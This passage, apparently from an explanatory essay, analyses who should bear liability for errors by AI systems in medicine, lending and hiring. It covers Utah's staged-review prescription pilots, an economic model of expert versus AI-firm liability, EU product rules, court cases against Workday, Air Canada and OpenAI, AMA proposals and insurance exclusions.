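Suppose the AI prescribes the wrong treatment for 2% of patients, and a physician recognises every error she sees. In the first stage, she would stop two wrong prescriptions. In the second, eight patients could start the wrong treatment before she corrected it. If the weekly sample then covered one patient in ten, she would see about two of the 20 errors among the next 1,000 patients, and the other 18 patients would have to notice the errors themselves.

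The stages are much better at finding common errors than rare ones. If the physician finds no serious error in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 it could be 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 500 cases. Restricting the list of drugs is therefore an important safeguard, because it limits how badly a rare error can hurt someone. Most acne creams and gels cause irritation at worst. However, doctors advise against some in pregnancy, and a patient whose rash isn't acne could lose time on the wrong treatment.

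Nolla's prices start at $4.99 a month. A physician's time on every case would soon cost more than that, so the company has a financial reason to reach the later stages. Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) works against that incentive by limiting the pilot to 12 months and forbidding Nolla to use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. The Utah Office of AI Policy also says it cannot approve a pilot without the signature of the agency that regulates the profession.

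Utah had already used staged review for an AI from Doctronic that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians review its output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that by October the state had added three more pilots, covering acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy.

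Both pilots are more cautious than Medicare's WISeR programme, which started in six states at once. But a physician's agreement with a prescription shows only that it looked reasonable from the information the AI had collected. To learn whether patients were harmed, someone has to ask them a few weeks later whether the treatment worked and whether they had a reaction. Physicians should also check a sample of the people the AI turned away, who are easy to overlook.

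## Can liability move the cost back to those who could have tested?

Liability makes an organisation pay for harm it does to other people, which can give a lender or a hospital a reason to run tests it would otherwise skip. It works only when people find out they were harmed, can prove what caused their loss, and have a defendant who can afford to pay. Even then, contracts and insurance may shift the cost to someone else.

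### How much of the loss has to come back

The invented lender skipped a $50,000 test that would have saved it $30,000 and its applicants $150,000. If the law made it pay for every applicant's loss, the test would save it $180,000, and the lender would run it. Liability for only about 13% of the applicants' losses would be enough, because the test would then save the lender another $20,000 in expected payments and cover its own cost.

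The lender is unlikely to pay for even 13% of the losses from wrong refusals. Suppose one wrongly refused applicant in ten learns of the mistake, and half of those can prove it. The lender then expects to pay for 5% of the losses, or $7,500, so it still skips the test. Courts could compensate for the missing claims by awarding each claimant more than she lost. Tripling the awards would raise the expected payments to $22,500, just enough to justify the test. The lender would pay for all the harm only if each successful claimant received 20 times her loss.

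Proof is a bigger problem in medicine. Families usually have to show that an error "more likely than not" caused the death. In the earlier example of a delayed cancer diagnosis, each death had only about a one-in-three chance of being avoidable, so all 90 families could lose and the hospital would pay nothing. Some courts will compensate a patient for the lost chance itself. Massachusetts has allowed this in medical cases since 2008, while England's highest court rejected such a claim in 2005. If the hospital paid each family a third of the value of a life, its total payment would roughly match the harm it caused, though some families would receive too much and others too little.

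A defendant also cannot lose more money than it has. A start-up with $2 million that might cause $20 million of injuries has reason to consider only a tenth of that cost when deciding how much to test.

Who pays also depends on the legal standard. Under negligence, the person harmed has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand treated a precaution as reasonable if it cost less than the expected loss it would prevent. By that test, skipping a $50,000 check that would prevent $180,000 of losses is careless. But courts in Britain and the United States seldom award damages in negligence for purely financial losses between strangers, so a refused applicant generally has to rely on a specific statute. Under strict liability, the defendant pays whether or not it was careless.

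### Should the expert pay, or the AI firm?

In De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, the question is which of two parties should pay when a client is harmed. An expert, such as a surgeon or a lawyer, has to choose between a safe option and a risky one, and can buy advice from an AI firm first. The paper illustrates its model with a set of numbers, given here in dollars by treating each unit as $1,000:

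- The risky option earns the expert $4,000. The safe option earns nothing and harms nobody.
- In 30% of cases, the risky option goes wrong. The client loses $20,000 and the expert suffers $4,000 of damage to her reputation.
- When the AI's output is reliable, it is always right. Otherwise it is a hallucination, which is right half the time by luck.
- Checking the output costs the expert $200 and exposes 80% of hallucinations.
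- The AI firm can pay to make its outputs reliable more often, but customers can't see whether it has.

Without the AI, the expert should choose the safe option, because the risky one earns $4,000 and causes an average loss of $7,200. With it, she takes the risky option only when the AI recommends it. Suppose the output is reliable 60% of the time, which makes it right 80% of the time. Over 1,000 cases, the results before she pays for the AI are:

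| | Follows the AI | Checks first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Risky options taken | 620 | 460 |
| Clients harmed | 60 | 12 |
| Expert's gain if the AI firm compensates clients | $2.24 million | $1.67 million |
| Expert's gain if she compensates them | $1.04 million | $1.43 million |

If the expert is liable, she checks, and 48 fewer clients are harmed. She doesn't check if the AI firm is liable, because checking costs her money and also makes her turn down profitable work.

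The AI firm has the opposite incentives. When it is liable and nobody checks, each extra percentage point of reliability saves it $30 per case in expected damages, so it has a reason to invest. When the expert is liable, the firm invests nothing, because improving the system saves it no damages and it can't charge more for an improvement customers can't see.

### Why the better rule can change

Someone choosing between the two rules has to decide whether checking or investment matters more, and the answer depends on how good the technology already is. Putting the same numbers through the formulas of De Chiara and colleagues gives the average gain per case for the expert, the AI firm and the client combined, after the cost of checks and improvements:

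| How often the AI is right at the start | Expert liable | AI firm liable |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | $196 | $0 (AI not used) |
| 80% | $1,428 | $1,380 |
| 90% | $2,044 | $2,189 |

An AI that is often wrong is worth using only if someone checks its output, which favours making the expert liable. As hallucinations become rarer, checking catches fewer errors, and the improvements the AI firm would make if it were liable become worth more than the checks. With these numbers, making the firm liable becomes the better rule once the AI is right about 83% of the time. Above about 95%, the expert would stop checking even if she were liable, so making her liable would achieve nothing.

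The rule with the bigger total gain can still harm more clients. In the last row, making the AI firm liable leads to about 16 harmed clients per 1,000 cases, compared with 6 when the expert is liable. The total gain is still higher when the AI firm is liable because the expert spends less on checks and turns down fewer cases that would have gone well. That is a fair trade in the model, where every harmed client receives full compensation, but it looks much worse if most of them never find out what went wrong.

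In the model, better checks can make the AI worse, because they reduce what a liable AI firm saves by improving it. If the expert catches 80% of hallucinations, an extra point of reliability saves the firm only $6 per case, compared with $30 if she catches none. An expert who cares a lot about her reputation may also refuse to use an AI system even though its maker would pay for any harm. She knows she would have little reason to check it, and the maker can't repair her reputation.

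Publishing the AI system's accuracy would remove much of the conflict. If customers could see how reliable the system was, the AI firm could charge more for a better one, and making the expert liable would give both the firm and the expert the right incentives. A regulator that required providers to publish sound test results might therefore achieve some of what lawsuits against them are meant to.

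The model assumes that the safe option hurts nobody, which is its most important simplification for the question of who bears the harm. A lender that turns down a loan or a doctor who decides against surgery has taken the "safe" option, so the model leaves out the harm from wrong refusals. It also assumes that there is only one AI firm, that both parties can afford to pay, and that they cannot change who pays by contract.

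### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has chosen to make providers strictly liable for only some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Products on the market before then stay under the 1985 rules.

The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Suppose an AI note-taker writes "15 mg daily" instead of weekly and the patient is poisoned. She could claim against the software's maker without showing that anyone was careless, but she would still have to show that the product was defective, that she was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. To help her prove this, courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, courts can also presume a defect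 or a causal link once she shows that it is likely.

She could still lose over what counts as a defect. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a maker might argue that nobody can expect a note-taker to be right every time. The directive's introductory text also says that information is not itself a product, so it is less clear whether the directive covers bad medical advice from a chatbot.

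The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss. An applicant who pays more interest after being wrongly refused credit cannot claim under it, nor can a tenant who loses a flat because a namesake was evicted. The directive therefore helps patients most and does very little for people harmed by lenders' and landlords' errors.

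The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped some refused applicants. It covered claims based on fault, which can include discrimination. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission said in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew the proposal later that year. Refused applicants now depend on their country's ordinary law and on data protection rules.

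### An applicant, a customer and a stranger

Derek Mobley's case against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen job applications, tests whether an applicant can sue the software's provider. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, alleged in 2023 that the software discriminated against him on all three grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). One rejection arrived at 1:50 am, less than an hour after he applied, which suggested to the court that no person had read the application.

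In 2024, the judge ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had handed it the job of rejecting candidates. Otherwise, an employer could avoid discrimination law by outsourcing the decision. In 2025, she allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. In June 2026, she ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge called this argument "odd" because it would apparently subject the company to the laws of every state and country where people apply for jobs, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

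These rulings concern who can be sued and under which laws. They don't establish that the software discriminated, and Workday denies that it did. Suing the provider still makes economic sense, because one test by Workday could protect applicants to thousands of employers. But as in lending, discrimination law probably gives an applicant no claim over a mistake that affects every group equally.

Jake Moffatt had a much easier case against Air Canada. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, he asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying his ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told him.

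In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay C$812, including C$651 in damages. Air Canada said it would comply and considered the matter closed.

Moffatt had a screenshot of the wrong answer, a written policy that contradicted it, and a receipt for his loss. Few people harmed by a credit score have comparable evidence. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts. C$812 would pay for very little testing, so the threat to a company depends on how many customers might claim. Most people who received a wrong answer would never have found out or would not have thought the money worth a claim.

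In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the output included a false claim that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzlement. Walters was neither the user nor the subject of anybody's decision. The journalist soon found that the claim was untrue and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a Georgia trial court ruled for the company in May 2025.

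The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT warned that it could make mistakes and the journalist himself had doubts. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent and had not lost anything. Because he had no loss, the ruling is a weak guide to cases where the plaintiff can prove one. A Minnesota solar company that sued Google in 2025 may be able to do so. It says customers cancelled contracts after an AI-written search summary falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it.

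In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. It is also unclear, as De Chiara and colleagues point out, whether this protection covers a hallucination, which the AI system itself creates but which draws on other people's writing.

### Doctors want someone else to pay

In most US states, health care providers are liable when an AI tool they use goes wrong, according to Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, a group that works on standards for medical AI. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes him describing a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. Hospitals are particularly worried about agents acting outside the hospitals' protected systems and exposing patients' records.

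The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants to move much of the liability away from doctors. In an issue brief covered by Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, it gave physicians, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities. It argued that doctors shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much about the tools is beyond their control. In November 2026, it called for federal and state laws, which Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, summarises:

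- Physicians who use an AI product as intended would be protected from liability if it injures a patient.
- Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product.
- AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance, and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

The AMA has an obvious interest in shielding its members, but the last proposal makes economic sense. Compulsory insurance would help when a small company can't afford to pay, and disclosure would let hospitals pay more for a better product. The first proposal is riskier because doctors would have less reason to check a product's output if they were protected whatever they did. The risk depends largely on whether using a product "as intended" includes reviewing its output.

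If it does, the AMA's proposal resembles another rule that De Chiara and colleagues studied, under which the expert pays unless she checked the output. That rule keeps doctors checking only if a court can establish whether they did. A click on "reviewed" would be poor evidence, because many physicians in the drafting experiment sent erroneous messages unedited.

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because hospitals can't see inside them. But AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk, and wants the Food and Drug Administration to keep its current approach to generative AI devices.

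A patient could end up with nobody to sue. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If a state protected the doctor and still allowed the developer that kind of defence, the family would have to show that the hospital was at fault or go without compensation.

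Patients who sue already face serious obstacles. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, quoted by Medical Brief, expects them to have trouble getting information about how an AI product works, proposing a reasonable alternative design, and proving that the product caused a bad outcome. The defendants may also blame each other. Michelle Mello of Stanford Law School is more optimistic that courts can resolve the legal questions.

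### When the doctor overrules the AI

A doctor who checks an AI system's output may sometimes fare worse in court for disagreeing with it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, in which mock jurors considered two simulated lawsuits against a radiologist. In one, the radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

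When the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient, but only about half did when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged it, and a little under two thirds did when it had not. The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so the AI's answer alone changed the verdicts.

This may be partly reasonable, because a warning from a good system gives a careful doctor reason to look again, and ignoring it could be negligent. But participants were less likely to rule against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong, which suggests that some had assumed it was nearly always right. If a system flags 50 scans and only five show cancer, a radiologist has to overrule it 45 times to do her job well, but a jury sees only the case in which overruling it was a mistake.

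Real trials have expert witnesses and jurors who argue with each other, so the size of the effect could differ in practice. The direction of the effect fits other work. Johns Hopkins researchers, whom Bettelheim also cites, found that people consistently held physicians more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators. Bernstein and colleagues have found that a doctor who has time to double-check could reduce her legal risk by doing so.

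### Who pays after the contracts and the insurance

The party a court holds liable may not be the one that pays, because a contract can include an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover the other's damages and legal costs. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework targets such clauses in vendors' contracts.

Suppose a vendor could spend $100,000 on a test that would prevent an error costing $500,000 in damages. If the vendor expects to pay those damages, the test saves it a net $400,000. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the vendor, the vendor spends $100,000 on the test and saves nothing. The hospital would be willing to pay for the test, but it may not have the access to run it or know that it is needed. The patient gets the same compensation either way, provided the hospital can pay, so someone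 who looked only at the judgment wouldn't see that the vendor had lost its financial incentive to test.

Indemnities can also strengthen incentives to prevent errors. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if someone sued them for copyright infringement over what its AI produced. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise encourages people to use the product and commits the company to preventing the errors it would have to pay for. A hospital might learn a lot about a vendor's confidence by asking for a similar promise about missed diagnoses.

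The EU's new directive forbids a company from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, but companies can still agree among themselves on who ultimately bears much of the cost.

Insurance has the opposite strengths. It helps ensure that a victim gets paid, but it weakens the reason to test if the premium stays the same whatever the policyholder does. Some insurers are now withdrawing cover for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026:

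| Verisk form | What an insurer can exclude |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, under a general liability policy |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and damage under a separate policy for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. A company whose chatbot defames a stranger could lose its insurance cover under either of the first two forms. A conventional credit model probably falls outside the definition, and general liability policies don't usually pay for a refused applicant's financial loss anyway.

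An exclusion written by the insurer W. R. Berkley goes further, removing cover for claims based on any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. It is designed for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans. A firm would normally look to its professional liability policy when its bad advice costs a client money, so this wording could matter much more to a deployer. It is unclear how many policies contain any of these exclusions, because insurers can choose whether to add them.

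A deployer without insurance has to pay for its own errors, which gives it a stronger reason to test. But if it has $1 million and causes a $5 million injury, the victim is left uncompensated for the other $4 million. Insurance priced by test results would be best. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold cover for AI performance since 2018 and assesses each system before insuring it. Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance, according to Tanner, and Anderson thinks this may be a sign that technology companies are starting to accept shared liability. An insurer that expects to pay for patients' injuries has a good reason to ask how Doctronic tested its system.

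### When liability makes people too careful

Critics of heavy liability worry that it will delay systems that would help people. The American Medical Association told the federal government in 2025 that concerns over liability were making physicians hesitate to adopt AI. The association was partly arguing for its own proposals, but liability can cause such hesitation when the law treats AI errors more strictly than human ones.

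The tool described earlier misses 60 of 1,000 patients, while the doctors it replaces would miss 80. If each missed diagnosis were worth $100,000 in damages and the hospital had to pay for every miss, it would owe $8 million with the doctors and $6 million with the tool, so it would have a financial reason to choose the tool. The result changes if the doctors pay only when they are negligent, in a quarter of their misses, while the tool's maker pays for all of its misses and passes the cost on. The doctors' errors then cost $2 million and the tool's cost $6 million, so the hospital would keep the doctors, and 20 more patients would go undiagnosed.

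The distortion arises because $6 million of harm goes uncompensated when doctors make the mistakes, so it isn't a reason to exempt the tool's maker from liability. A scheme that compensated patients for missed diagnoses, whether the error was a doctor's or the tool's, would remove the distortion but would be expensive to fund.

Fear of lawsuits can also lead to unnecessary work. Bernstein is concerned about defensive medicine, in which doctors order follow-up scans to protect themselves. If the radiologist in the earlier example sends all 50 flagged patients for more tests, 45 of them go through the worry and expense of tests they didn't need. Insurers pay for most of the scans and patients pay the rest, while the radiologist's legal risk falls.

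De Chiara and colleagues find a similar waste under the rule that lets an expert avoid liability by checking the AI's advice. In low-risk work, where she would follow favourable advice anyway, she may check it only to shift liability to the AI firm. This is more likely when the check is poor, because a check that seldom finds anything wrong nearly always lets her proceed without being liable.

Evidence from medical devices supports both sides. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, studied a sudden rise in liability risk around 1990 for US companies that supplied plastics for medical implants. It found that patenting of implants fell sharply, even though the suppliers, not the implant makers, faced the new risk. A company that sells a general-purpose AI model might likewise stop supplying medical firms if those sales brought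 in little of its revenue but exposed it to large claims.

In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that state laws limiting the liability of health care providers were followed by less patenting of medical devices, especially in fields where patients sue often. Doctors who might be sued over an error will pay for equipment that prevents it. If states shield doctors from liability for AI errors, they may also shrink the market for AI that makes fewer errors, unless hospitals and vendors take on that liability.
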